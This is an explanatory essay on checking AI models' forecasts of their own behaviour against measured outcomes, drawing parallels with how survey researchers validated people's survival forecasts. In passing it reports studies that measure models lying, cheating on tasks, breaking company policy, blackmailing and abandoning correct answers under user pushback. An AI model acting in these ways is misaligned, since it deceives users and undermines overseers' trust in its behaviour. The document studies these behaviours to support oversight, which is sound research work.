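# Can AI models' predictions of their own behaviour be validated like people's survival forecasts?

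## Forecasting one's own future: people and AI models

Since 1992, interviewers for a large American survey have asked people in late middle age for "the chances you will live to be 75 or more". In the last few years, researchers have begun to ask AI models a similar question, whether they will refuse a given request. In both cases, the respondents predict something about themselves that others can check, either by waiting to see who lives to 75 or by sending the model the request.

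People's survival forecasts have been studied for much longer than AI models' self-predictions, and economists and demographers have had three decades to learn how to check them. They compare a subjective survival probability (a person's own stated chance of living to a given age) with recorded deaths, official survival rates, and what a stranger could have guessed from facts such as whether the person smokes. The same checks suit a model's self-prediction, which is its advance statement of what it will do or how often it will do it. In both cases, researchers measure the outcome independently of the forecast.

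### The survey and its survival question

The survey is the Health and Retirement Study, which the University of Michigan runs with funding from the US National Institute on Aging. *Cohort Profile* (Sonnega, Faul and colleagues, 2014) describes its first members as people born between 1931 and 1941, then aged 51 to 61, and their spouses of any age. Interviewers return every two years, and every six years the study recruits a younger group so that the sample still represents all Americans over 50. A US government summary, *Health and Retirement Study (HRS)*, gives the sample size as about 20,000 people.

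Hurd and McGarry (1995), in *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, analysed the first round of answers. Interviewers showed respondents a scale from 0 ("absolutely no chance") to 10 ("absolutely certain") and asked them to rate their chances of living to 75, then to 85. Dividing each answer by ten gives a probability. About 98% of respondents answered, a very high rate for a question about one's own death. Economists wanted these numbers because people's saving for old age should depend on how long they expect to live. Until then, economists modelling saving had generally assumed that everyone expected to live as long as the official average.

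The wording has changed since. In the Health and Retirement Study's *HRS 2020 -- Section P* (2020), the questionnaire's expectations section, interviewers ask for a "percent chance" from 0 to 100, starting with a practice question about rain tomorrow. They still ask people under 65 about reaching 75. They ask older respondents about an age eleven to fifteen years ahead, up to 100, and don't ask people aged 90 or over. If someone under 65 answers exactly 50 about reaching 75, the interviewer asks whether they think the two outcomes are about equally likely or are just unsure. An answer of 50 can be a forecast or just mean "I don't know", and the same is true when a model answers "50%".

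Sonnega and colleagues report that a stand-in, usually a spouse or other relative, answers about 9% of the interviews in each round because the respondent is unable or unwilling to take part. Interviewers do not ask stand-ins about survival chances, so the forecasts come disproportionately from people well enough to be interviewed.

*Validating Mortality Ascertainment in the Health and Retirement Study* (Weir, 2016) describes the two steps the study uses to trace deaths. In each round, staff try to reach every member still thought to be alive. If they learn of a death, they record it and ask the next of kin for a final interview. They later search the National Death Index, a national file of death records, for the deaths they have heard about and for people they have lost track of, including those who left the study years earlier. Of 12,615 known deaths before 2012, the first step caught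 95.9% and the second 96.6%, with a large overlap. Weir also checked that few deaths had escaped both steps. Given the age, sex and race of the sample, official death rates implied about 9,112 deaths among the members he followed, and the study had recorded 9,084. The Health and Retirement Study's *Data Announcements* now list a death-index file that runs to 2023. The count of deaths doesn't depend on what respondents predicted or on their willingness to cooperate.

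### Asking a model, then watching it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. From the conversation so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies.

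A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Replies to the same prompt often vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. Adding in a different order changes the rounding slightly, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The replies then diverge from that point.

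Even a model's decision to refuse a harmful request can vary from one run to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialise the random sampling). Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the twenty tries. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5% to 12%, though some of those changes came from the judge. The tested models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the percentages may not carry over. But for leading models too, the answer to "will you refuse this?" is often a rate rather than a yes or no.

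A single forecast is easier to check for a model than for a person, because researchers can repeat the model's situation. If a woman gives herself a 70% chance of surviving her sixties, they will see only one outcome, so they have to group everyone who said 70% and count how many lived. With a model, they can send the same request twenty times and compare its forecast with how often the predicted behaviour occurs, though twenty samples give only a rough estimate of that frequency.

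Collecting a self-prediction from a model is simple. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) showed a model a request and asked whether it would refuse, how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and how harmful the request was. He then sent the request on its own in a new conversation, classified the reply, and compared it with the forecast. He used 300 requests, from plainly safe to plainly harmful, each with two paraphrases.

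Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) described an earlier version of the procedure in *Looking Inward*. They noticed that a model asked "what would your output be, given this prompt?" can simply respond to the prompt without forecasting anything. So they asked about a property of the reply instead, such as its second character, or whether the number it gave would be odd or even.

Testing a model's behaviour in a fresh conversation matters because a model produces each reply from the text it is given, and if that text includes its own forecast, the forecast can shape the behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) measured stated intentions and behaviour first within one conversation and then in separate ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, the agreement between intentions and behaviour collapsed when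 the conversations were separate. Survey researchers hardly have to worry about this, because the survival forecast a person gives at 55 is unlikely to affect when they die.

Outcomes are harder to establish for models than for people. A death has a date and a certificate, but someone has to judge whether a reply is a refusal, and replies such as "I can't help with that, but here is something close to it" fall in between. When Larsen had two different models judge the same replies, they agreed on 89.1% of them, so some apparent failures of self-prediction may be disputed labels.

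### Refusals, errors and actions

Refusals are the simplest behaviour to ask a model to predict, because the request fits in one message and the model replies immediately. The only difficulty is labelling which replies are refusals.

To test whether a model can predict its own errors, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, ask models how likely they are to answer a given question correctly, then check the predictions against an answer key. They also ask whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. They can check this without an answer key, by running both versions of the prompt several times and seeing whether the most common answer changes.

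Actions are what a model does when a situation puts it under pressure or gives it tools to use. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) covers actions such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, cheating on a task, lying, and breaking a company's policy while using its software. Blandfort and Pawar measure each one as a rate within a condition, which is one type of situation. For abandoned answers, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer in that subject. Long tasks are the hardest to forecast because the model's behaviour depends on how the user and the software respond at each step, and a model that has read only the opening has to guess those responses.

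Several other kinds of statement look like self-predictions but need different tests. One is a confidence rating given after an answer, when the model is assessing text it has already written. The 1-to-5 ratings that Gondil collects, by contrast, are part of the self-prediction, because they come before the event and attach to a forecast. A second kind is an explanation of past behaviour, such as a reply to "Why did you refuse?" The outcome is already known by then, and a fluent speaker can fit a story to any outcome, so the outcome can't prove the explanation wrong as it could a forecast.

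Reports of inner states are even harder to validate. Binder and colleagues hope that a model able to introspect might one day tell people whether it is suffering, but there is no later event against which to check its answer. Similarly, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study ask about symptoms of depression and satisfaction with life, and no death record could show those answers to be mistaken. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep their work separate from research on inner states. They count a self-prediction as correct whenever it matches the behaviour, whether the model drew on something internal, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models act. In the same way, a man who expects to reach 75 because most men do may well be right without drawing on any knowledge of himself.

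### Base rates, covariates and life tables

Whether a correct forecast deserves any credit depends on how easy it was to make. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs overall. If a bus is late on one morning in ten, a passenger who predicts "on time" every day will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about that day's bus. Zeng and colleagues give an equivalent example for models. If edits to the prompt change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can score 95% by always forecasting no change.

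A covariate is an observable fact that we can use to help predict an outcome without asking the forecaster. Smoking is a covariate for survival, and Hurd and McGarry found that smokers gave themselves lower chances of survival. The type of request is a covariate for refusal, because any model is more likely to refuse a question about making explosives than one about birthday cakes.

A life table lists official survival rates by age and sex, and a life insurer pricing a policy for a customer of 55 would start from one. Statisticians take the share of people at each age who died within the year and chain the shares together. If *q*₅₅ is the chance that a man of 55 dies before turning 56, then his chance of reaching 75 is

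(1 − *q*₅₅) × (1 − *q*₅₆) × … × (1 − *q*₇₄).

The 1990 life table that Hurd and McGarry used gives a survival probability of 0.60 for men and 0.75 for women. These probabilities depend on which year's death rates are used. For men, the probability was 0.54 in the 1980 table and 0.62 in one projected for 2000, so a man of 55 who said 62% in 1992 may have been allowing for medical progress rather than being overoptimistic. The table also gives the same probability to a marathon runner and a heavy smoker of the same age and sex, so people's own forecasts could be more accurate.

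AI models have no equivalent of an official life table. The nearest thing is the cross-model mean, which Blandfort and Pawar compute from other models' measured behaviour in the same condition. It uses much less data than a life table does. Their pool had twelve entries, and some of these were the same model with and without extra reasoning.

There are three things to find out about any self-prediction. The first is whether it is accurate, meaning both that events happen as often as the model forecast and that the model can tell the cases where they will happen from the cases where they won't. The second is whether it adds information. Suppose a 55-year-old smoker puts his chance of reaching 75 at 45%, and an actuary who knows only his age, sex and smoking habit would give the same figure. The actuary learns nothing from the smoker's answer, even if it is excellent. If the smoker had known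 of a heart murmur that wasn't recorded on any form, the actuary could have learned something new from his answer.

The third is whether the forecast is useful to an overseer, the person who decides where a model may run and what it may do there. Even an accurate forecast of a single refusal may not be useful, because sending the request and reading the reply takes almost no effort. The case for asking the model is stronger when its behaviour is hard to observe directly. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet in use, and that long tasks with tools take many resources to stage and are hard to measure faithfully. But an overseer who wants forecasts about those settings will also have few outcomes to check them against, and will have to assume that the model's accuracy on easily tested questions carries over to ones that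 are hard to test. Gondil suggests a more modest use that doesn't require this assumption, in which the model handles requests where it is confident of its forecast and a human reviewer handles the rest.

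## How survival forecasts were tested against deaths

The youngest people in the Health and Retirement Study's original age group, born in 1941, did not turn 75 until 2016. Economists wanted to know long before then whether the survival forecasts from 1992 were worth using. They began with tests that did not depend on any deaths and moved on to harder ones as respondents died. The table lists the six main tests, roughly from easiest to hardest to pass, each with a counterpart for an AI model's self-prediction.

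| Test | Question about survival forecasts | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | Does the average answer match the life table? | Does the average forecast match how often the behaviour occurs? |
| Known risks | Do smokers and ill people give lower answers? | Does the model forecast more refusals for more harmful requests? |
| Retest | Do people give a similar answer when interviewers ask again? | Does the model give a similar forecast when researchers repeat or reword the question? |
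| News | Do answers change after a diagnosis or a death in the family? | Does the forecast change when something that affects the behaviour changes? |
| Outcomes | Do people with low answers die sooner? | Does the behaviour occur more often where the model gave it a higher chance? |
| Incremental information | Do answers still predict deaths once researchers have used the covariates? | Does the forecast still help someone who knows the type of request and how other models respond? |

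### Averages, risk factors and repeated answers

A person's answer can differ from the life table without being wrong, because people know things about themselves that the table leaves out. But some people have better prospects than the table implies and others have worse, so the differences should cancel out in a large group's average. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* explains this reasoning before using it to test answers in India.

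*The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (Hurd and McGarry, 2002) compared the 1992 answers of the study's original age group with the 1990 life table. On average, they gave themselves a 64.5% chance of reaching 75, close to the table's 67.7%, and a 42.7% chance of reaching 85, well above the table's 34.9%.

The average forecast for survival to 75 was close to the life table because women's and men's errors partly offset each other. Women gave an average chance of 66%, compared with 75% in the table, while men gave 62%, compared with 59%. Hurd and McGarry suggest that people judge by the deaths they see around them, among both men and women, and don't adjust enough for their own sex. A matching average is also weak evidence that people can predict their own survival. If every respondent had answered 68%, the average would have matched the table almost exactly without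 showing anything about individual prospects.

People overestimated their chances of living to 85, and Elder (2007), in *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, suspected that this was because many of them don't realise how steeply the yearly risk of death rises with age. If the risk stayed constant, a 65-year-old's chance of living twenty more years would be the square of the chance of living ten more. Someone who said 70% for age 75 would then say 49% for age 85. Elder found that among 817 respondents aged exactly 65, answers for 85 averaged only 4 percentage points below the square of their answers for 75. A typical American man's risk of dying within the year actually rose from under 2% at 65 to over 12% at 85.

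The answers vary with known risks, mostly in the right direction. Hurd and McGarry report that in the 1994 round, current smokers gave themselves a 59% chance of reaching 75, while people who had never smoked gave themselves 66%. The richest quarter averaged 70% and the poorest 57%. However, former smokers gave almost the same answer as people who had never smoked, although their death rate was about 50% higher after adjusting for other covariates. They seem to have assumed that quitting ended the danger. A smoker can also pass this test just by knowing that smoking kills, which an outsider knows too.

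*Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations* (de Bresser, 2019) tested whether people repeat their answers, using a Dutch panel whose members answered two surveys in the same month, usually within about a week. One survey used a scale from 0 to 10 and the other a percentage. The correlation between the two answers was 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the target age, about as high as for questions about well-being. Only around 20% of the pairs were identical.

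Rounding explains some of the mismatch, since a person who picks 7 out of 10 may mean anything from 65% to 75%. When de Bresser allowed for the coarser scale, 25% to 37% of the pairs were compatible. Allowing for as much rounding as possible raised the figure to between 61% and 77%, but that standard is generous enough to count 100% on one survey as compatible with 55% on the other. If the differences between a person's two answers are random, a correlation of 0.6 means that about 40% of the variation in answers across people is random noise, which cannot help to predict when anyone will die.

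### News about health and family

Hurd and McGarry also tracked how people's answers changed between 1992 and 1994. Respondents whose self-rated health fell from good to poor cut their stated chance of reaching 75 by an average of 16 points. Those whose health rose from fair to excellent raised it by 19. A new cancer diagnosis lowered the answer by 11 points, after allowing for other events. Most other new diagnoses were also associated with lower answers, but there were too few cases of each to rule out chance.

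The death of a parent was the most revealing news. People whose mother died before 75 lowered their estimated chance of reaching 75 by 12 points and of reaching 85 by 20. If she died between 75 and 85, they barely changed their estimate for 75 but lowered their estimate for 85 by 8 points. This makes sense because a mother who died at 80 had reached 75, so her death is a reason to lower only the estimate for 85. A father's death before 75 lowered the estimate for 75 by about as much as a mother's did.

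The same deaths had no detectable effect on how people rated their current health on the survey's five-step scale from excellent to poor, although new illnesses did affect that rating. A parent's early death doesn't make a healthy person of 55 any less healthy today, but it may point to an inherited disease that will appear at 70. If people had based their survival answers only on their present health, those answers should have stayed as steady as their health ratings after the deaths. Hurd and McGarry conclude that the answers reflect people's expectations about the future as well as their present health.

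The evidence for this is only suggestive. Fewer than 50 respondents lost a mother under 75 between the two interviews, and fewer than 25 lost a father that young, so a small effect on self-rated health could have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear whether people were reasoning about inheritance. Losing a spouse lowered people's stated chance of living to 75 by 9 points, but losing a sibling had no effect, even though only siblings share recent ancestry. Widowhood may raise the risk of death, so the reaction to losing a spouse could be sensible. But Hurd and McGarry acknowledge that a parent's death may also affect people's answers by reminding them that they will die.

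People respond much less to news that isn't personal. Each year someone survives should raise their chance of reaching 75, by about 0.9 percentage points according to the life table. When Elder tracked the same people over time, their answers rose by 0.01 points a year. Declining health explains part of the gap, but even after he allowed for health, their answers rose far more slowly than the life table implies.

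In 2006, interviewers asked a tenth of the sample to guess how many out of 100 people of their age and sex would reach the target age, told them the real figure, and then asked again about their own chances. Elder found that respondents under 65 raised their own forecast by only about a third of a point for every 10 points by which the real figure exceeded their guess.

### Two years of deaths

Hurd and McGarry tested whether people who gave low answers died sooner, which the earlier tests don't show. They took 11,090 people who had answered for themselves in 1992, when they were 46 to 65, and checked who was still alive at the second interview about two years later. By then 183 had died and 10,642 were alive. Hurd and McGarry couldn't establish what had happened to the other 265.

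Those who died had given themselves an average chance of 0.45 of reaching 75 and 0.28 of reaching 85, compared with 0.65 and 0.43 among survivors. The forecasts were clearly related to who died, but two years of deaths can't show whether the probabilities were accurate. A man of 55 who gives himself a 45% chance of reaching 75 is making a forecast about the next twenty years, so his being alive at 57 neither confirms nor refutes it.

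It is harder to show that the answers add anything to what researchers already know about the respondents. To test this, Hurd and McGarry fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of covariates into a probability, here that of dying between the two interviews. The covariates included age, sex, race, marital status, schooling, income, wealth, smoking, body weight and nine medical conditions. They then added the stated chance of reaching 75 as another covariate.

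The stated chance had a coefficient, or weight, of −1.03, so people who gave higher answers were less likely to die than people with the same recorded illnesses and habits who gave lower ones. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the odds, raising the answer from 0 to 100% multiplies the odds of dying by *e*^−1.03, or about 0.36. An answer 20 points higher, like the gap between the average answers of those who survived and those who died, goes with odds about 19% lower.

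When Hurd and McGarry also controlled for self-rated health, the coefficient shrank to −0.60, meaning that a survival forecast 20 points higher was associated with about 11% lower odds of dying. A little over 40% of the original effect therefore overlapped with people's ratings of their own health. The remaining effect was still unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that the forecasts added information beyond those ratings.

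The survival answer did not make deaths much easier to predict. Hurd and McGarry used a pseudo-*R*² to measure how well their formula fitted. This statistic is 0 for a formula with no useful covariates. Theirs was 0.025, and adding the survival answer had raised it by only 7%. Adding self-rated health raised it by a further 14%. This version of the statistic cannot reach 1 when the outcome is rare. Its maximum at a death rate of 1.7% is about 0.16, so the formula achieved roughly a sixth of what was possible. An insurer who had already asked about smoking, cancer and heart attacks would have gained a little by also asking for a survival forecast, and more by asking about general health.

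The link between answers and deaths also holds outside the United States and over longer periods. *Subjective life expectancy is a risk factor for perceived health status* (Kim and Kim, 2017) used a Korean survey that followed 10,244 people from 2006 to 2014. At any given time, people who had put their chances of survival at 0% were dying at about twice the rate of people who had said 90% to 100%. Death rates fell step by step between these groups, although people who said 70% to 80% did not clearly differ from the most confident group.

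### Forecasts against the life table

People's survival forecasts may add information to the covariates and still predict deaths less well than a life table. Elder compared the forecasts with the life table using deaths up to 2004, including deaths in a much older group first interviewed in 1993. For people aged 65 and over, a formula that used only their own forecasts had a pseudo-*R*² of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for one that used only the life table. Adding the forecasts to the life table improved the predictions modestly.

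Much of the life table's advantage comes from accounting for age. Older people were asked about surviving another 11 to 15 years. That is far more likely at 66 than at 88, but respondents' answers did not fall enough with age. In the 1993 sample, 69-year-olds underestimated their chances by about 7 percentage points. Fewer than 9% of those aged 85 to 89 in 1995 were alive in 2004, yet their average stated chance of surviving to a date after 2004 had been about four times that. The life table had less of an advantage among people under 65, who vary less in age and were all asked about surviving to 75.

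In *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?*, Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2017) compared the 1992 forecasts of 6,758 people, then aged 54 to 65, with whether each person lived to 75. On average, respondents had put their chance of reaching 75 at 64%. About 73% reached it, so as a group they were too pessimistic by almost 9 points. Men's average forecast was 63%, and 68% of them survived. Women's average forecast was 65%, and 78% survived, a gap of 12.7 points.

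Bago d'Uva and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the gap between it and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and death as 0, and then averaged the scores. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% scores 0.25 whether the person lives or dies. The respondents averaged 0.259, slightly worse than if they had all answered 50%. They would have averaged 0.198 if they had all given the group's actual survival rate of 73%.

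Comparing people's forecasts with a survival rate that nobody could have known in 1992 is a little unfair. Life tables are a fairer comparison because anyone could have looked them up. The journal version, *Who can predict their own demise?* (2017), finds that the forecasts were also less accurate than life-table probabilities based on age and sex alone.

The errors were large partly because many people answered 0, 50 or 100, which survey researchers call focal answers. In this sample 7% of people said 0, 22% said 50 and 22% said 100, about half of all answers. An answer of 100 meant certainty, but no one in their fifties can be certain of reaching 75. Because the gaps are squared, a person who said 100% and died at 70 adds 1 to the total, four times as much as someone who said 50% and also died at 70.

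Focal answers still carry information, although not every 100% can be taken literally. Elder grouped people by their answers and found that death rates fell steadily as answers rose from 0%, except among those who gave the highest answers. The death rate for people who said 50% fell between those of the groups on either side. But people who said 100% died more often than people who gave any other answer above 50%, and over a tenth of them were dead by 2004, when hardly anyone in the group had yet reached 75. De Bresser's Dutch data also suggest that most people who say 50% mean something by it. About 15% of all answers were 50%, but only 3% to 4% of people gave that answer for every target age, as they might if they used it to mean "don't know".

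### Informative but inaccurate

Hurd and McGarry found that the answers help to predict deaths, and Bago d'Uva and colleagues found them less accurate than a coin-toss forecast. Both findings can be true of the same answers. Suppose a life table gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of reaching 75, but 50 of them actually have an 80% chance because of a hidden advantage, and the other 50 have a 60% chance. Everyone senses which half they belong to but exaggerates the difference, so the first 50 say 100% and the others say 30%.

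These answers sort the group perfectly by their chance of survival, which the life table can't do. But their average squared error is 0.265, worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone a 50% chance and much worse than the life table's 0.21. A researcher who had followed an earlier group could correct the answers by reading "100%" as 80% and "30%" as 60%. The error would then fall to 0.20, lower than the life table's.

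A regression makes this kind of repair automatically. If every respondent in 1992 had halved their answer, Hurd and McGarry's coefficient would have doubled and their formula would have predicted deaths just as well. So their test was lenient towards exaggeration and bias, while Bago d'Uva and colleagues took each number at face value. A record of an AI model's past forecasts and behaviour would allow the same repair, but someone with only its latest forecast would have to take it at face value.

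The real answers helped predict who would survive to 75, but much less than those in the example. People who reached 75 had put their chances only 9 points higher, on average, than people who didn't. If we picked one person at random from each group, the survivor would have given the higher answer 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues also broke the error down into its sources. Using the base rate would have given an error of 0.198. Relative to that, the connection between people's answers and their survival lowered the error by 0.035, while average pessimism raised it by 0.008. Noise, meaning differences between people's answers that were unrelated to who survived, had by far the largest effect, raising the error by 0.088. Respondents did know something about their own prospects, but noise raised the error by more than twice as much as that knowledge lowered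 it. Bago d'Uva and colleagues calculate that, for most financial decisions that depend on living a long time, people would have done better to rely on the base rate than on their own answers.

### Did people foresee the new life tables?

Noise cancels out when researchers average many answers, so forecasts that are poor for individuals might still be useful for a population. Perozek (2005), in *Using Subjective Expectations to Forecast Longevity*, tested this idea with the 1992 answers of people aged 52 and 57. Each person had estimated their chances of reaching 75 and 85, which gave two points on a survival curve. Perozek added a third point, a near-zero chance of reaching 110, then fitted a smooth curve for each person and combined the curves into a life table based on people's own expectations.

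She then compared it with the official tables that actuaries at the US Social Security Administration published in 1992 and revised in 2004. The table below shows the remaining years of life for people aged 52 in 1992. The range in the middle column comes from using two formulas for the curve.

| | Official table, 1992 | People's own answers, 1992 | Official table, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 25.9 | 26.5 to 28.2 | 26.7 |
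| Women | 30.9 | 27.9 to 29.9 | 30.4 |

The actuaries raised their figure for men and lowered it for women, both toward the 1992 answers, which narrowed the official gap between the sexes from 5 years to 3.7. Perozek argues that people know things about their own health, habits and families that actuaries extrapolating from past death rates do not, and that the women's answers implied a further downward revision.

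Another possible explanation is that people fail to allow for the difference between the sexes, as Hurd and McGarry suggest. Men's answers would then be too high and women's too low in any year, so they would seem to have predicted any narrowing of the official gap. The details also don't fit well with foresight. The actuaries lowered women's life expectancy because they now expected more deaths after 85, and they slightly raised women's chance of reaching 75. But women's own answers were low mainly because they were pessimistic about the years before 90, including their chances of reaching 75.

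Later evidence counts against Perozek's reading too. In Bago d'Uva and colleagues' study, women reached 75 far more often than they had expected. Elder found that successive groups of respondents gave much the same answers from 1992 to 2004, while the life tables improved. By the end of that period, the average chance they gave of reaching 75 was more than 10 percentage points below the official figure. People who could foresee changes in longevity should have raised their answers.

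### How predictable is death?

Respondents may have forecast badly partly because nobody can forecast an individual death well. In *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, Breen and Seltzer tried to predict the age at death of 121,000 American men who were born in 1910 and died between the ages of 65 and 95. They used social and economic facts from the 1940 census, when the men were 29 or 30. Their best model, which combined seven machine-learning methods, explained 1.3% of the variation in age at death and predicted that nearly all the men would die between 76 and 82.

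The model did so poorly even though, at 65, men with a college degree could expect to live nearly three years longer than men with only elementary schooling. Within each group, some men died in their late sixties and others after 95, and a three-year difference in averages is small compared with that spread. Breen and Seltzer also point out that most studies of this kind pool people of different ages and predict who will die within a few years, so most of their predictive accuracy comes from age. Age also accounted for much of the life table's advantage in Elder's comparison.

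Someone with better information could improve on 1.3%, because census facts from a man's youth don't include things like his blood pressure at 60. In *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity*, Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026) trained 12 statistical and machine-learning models on more than 150 predictors from the Health and Retirement Study. Habits, health history and finances were among the most useful predictors. The models were fairly good at telling people at high risk from people at low risk, but they failed to explain most of the differences in how long individuals lived. Simple and elaborate models performed about equally well, so the obstacle is probably the information in the survey, or chance, rather than the choice of model.

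A survey respondent can't be expected to overcome that uncertainty either, but it accounts for only part of the respondents' errors. The life table is subject to the same uncertainty and uses two facts about each person instead of 150, yet it is still more accurate than people's own forecasts. Respondents had an error score of 0.259. Predicting the base rate for everyone would have scored 0.198, and the remaining 0.061 came from the answers respondents chose to give.

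Badolato and colleagues found that both their models' predictions and people's own forecasts of their lifespans were less accurate for men, Black Americans and people with little education. The lower accuracy for men, at least, seems to arise because their survival rate is closer to 50%, which makes each man's survival more uncertain. Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that men's average squared error was larger than women's, 0.273 against 0.245. But always stating the base rate would have scored 0.218 for men and 0.173 for women, so women fell further short of that benchmark despite their smaller errors. Raw errors would be just as hard to compare between two AI models that refuse at different rates.

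Less educated people made larger errors partly because their answers were noisier. The answers of people without a high school diploma had about twice as much noise as those of college graduates. Graduates' errors were smaller, but not because they were better at predicting which of them would die early. Among women with degrees, those who reached 75 had given answers only 4 points higher than those who didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

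## What to score and which measures to use

Researchers can put a model in the same situation repeatedly, so they have to decide what to compare its forecast with. They can use a single reply, the most common reply over several runs, or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs.

Suppose a model refuses a request in half of its runs and forecasts a 50% chance of refusal. No forecast could be better. If researchers check it against one reply, counting a refusal as 1 and any other reply as 0, the squared error is 0.25 whichever way the reply goes. If they check it against the rate, the error is zero. In general, when a model forecasts *p* and refuses in a share *r* of its runs, the squared error averaged over the separate replies is

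(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first part is the error in the forecast. The second comes from the randomness of the replies, and no forecast can reduce it. Researchers can separate the two parts by repeating a request, but they can't do this for one person's survival.

Scoring a forecast against a single reply can therefore make a good forecaster look worse than it is. Larsen compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four small models he tested, with the verdict from many samples. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. At the higher temperature, a model that correctly predicted its usual reply to every request would still be marked wrong on nearly one in ten. Consistency also varied with the type of request. For 89% of requests involving copyrighted material, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies, while no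 self-harm request was that unstable.

A rate from a few runs is also crude. Gondil calculated each request's refusal rate from the replies to it and its two paraphrases, so the rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. He reports that almost no requests had rates between 40% and 60% and concludes that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous, but rates based on three replies would rarely fall in that range even if the behaviour were ambiguous.

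Five runs can be enough to reveal a large error. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a programming problem would use at least one of a list of standard functions. It forecast 92%, but only one of five solutions used any of them. If the true rate were 92%, a count that low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five runs.

### Many people or many situations

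Researchers in survival studies ask many people one question, so they can judge a group's forecasts but not any one person's. The Health and Retirement Study samples the whole population of older Americans, so researchers can also draw some conclusions about those who never took part.

Most model studies ask one model about many situations. In Blandfort and Pawar's final tests, each correlation compares a model's forecasts with its behaviour across 7 to 33 conditions. This can show whether the model can predict which situations make it more likely to lie or cheat, but not whether it can predict anything distinctive about itself, because the same situations may affect every model in the same way. To test that, researchers have to compare several models in the same situation, much as surveys compare people of the same age. The conditions also don't represent everything a model will meet in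 use, so a good score applies only to situations like those in the test.

Kocielnik and colleagues use a third design, in which they keep the task fixed and vary the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). This gives about 54 pairs of self-reports and behaviours for each model and task. The correlation across these pairs shows whether a model's self-reports and behaviour change together when its set-up changes.

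Pooling forecasts from several models can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. If one model refuses 80% of a set of requests and forecasts an 80% chance of refusal for each, while another refuses 20% and forecasts 20% for each, their pooled forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, even though neither model's forecasts distinguish the requests it will refuse from the rest. Differences in age had a similar effect in the survival data. Blandfort and Pawar, like Kocielnik and colleagues, avoid this by calculating a correlation within each model before averaging.

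The number of conditions limits what a single correlation can show, however many replies researchers collect in each. With seven conditions, forecasts unrelated to the model's behaviour would reach a correlation of 0.75 about one time in 40.

### Noise ceilings

Measured rates contain sampling error, so even a perfect forecaster would not match them exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score such a forecaster could get. For a correlation, it is

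ceiling = √[variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance of sampling error)].

Suppose a model's true refusal rates average 50% across the conditions and typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points. If researchers measure each rate with 20 replies, sampling error typically shifts it by another 11 points. Even a forecaster that knew every true rate would reach a correlation of only about 0.67 with the measured rates. With 100 replies per condition, it would reach about 0.90. Readers need to know this maximum to tell whether a correlation of 0.5 reflects mediocre forecasts or measurements too noisy to allow a much better result.

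Researchers don't know the true rates, so they must estimate the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar treat the measured rates as true and simulate the measurement twice, with the same number of replies. The correlation between the two simulated sets estimates their reliability. They average this over 300 pairs and take the square root to get the ceiling. They drop any combination of model and evaluation with reliability below 0.5, because sampling error then outweighs real differences. This removed six of the 108 combinations.

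They dropped nine more because the model didn't show the behaviour in any condition, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. Eight of the nine involved leading models. If a model correctly forecasts that it will never blackmail anyone, a correlation can't measure that accuracy, so this part of the evidence is missing for some of the best-behaved models. Squared error could have scored those forecasts.

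Estimates of the ceiling can be too high or too low. Sampling error has already spread out the measured rates, so a simulation that starts from them tends to set the ceiling too high. In the example with 20 replies, it would give about 0.8 instead of 0.67. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examined four common estimators used with brain recordings and found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings.

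### When the acting model can see its forecast

A model that can read its own forecast may act to match it. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses in a card game, tended to adopt it, although nobody had told them to be consistent.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) is about forecasts that affect their own outcomes. It calls a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate once the forecaster has made it. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the numbers in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate.

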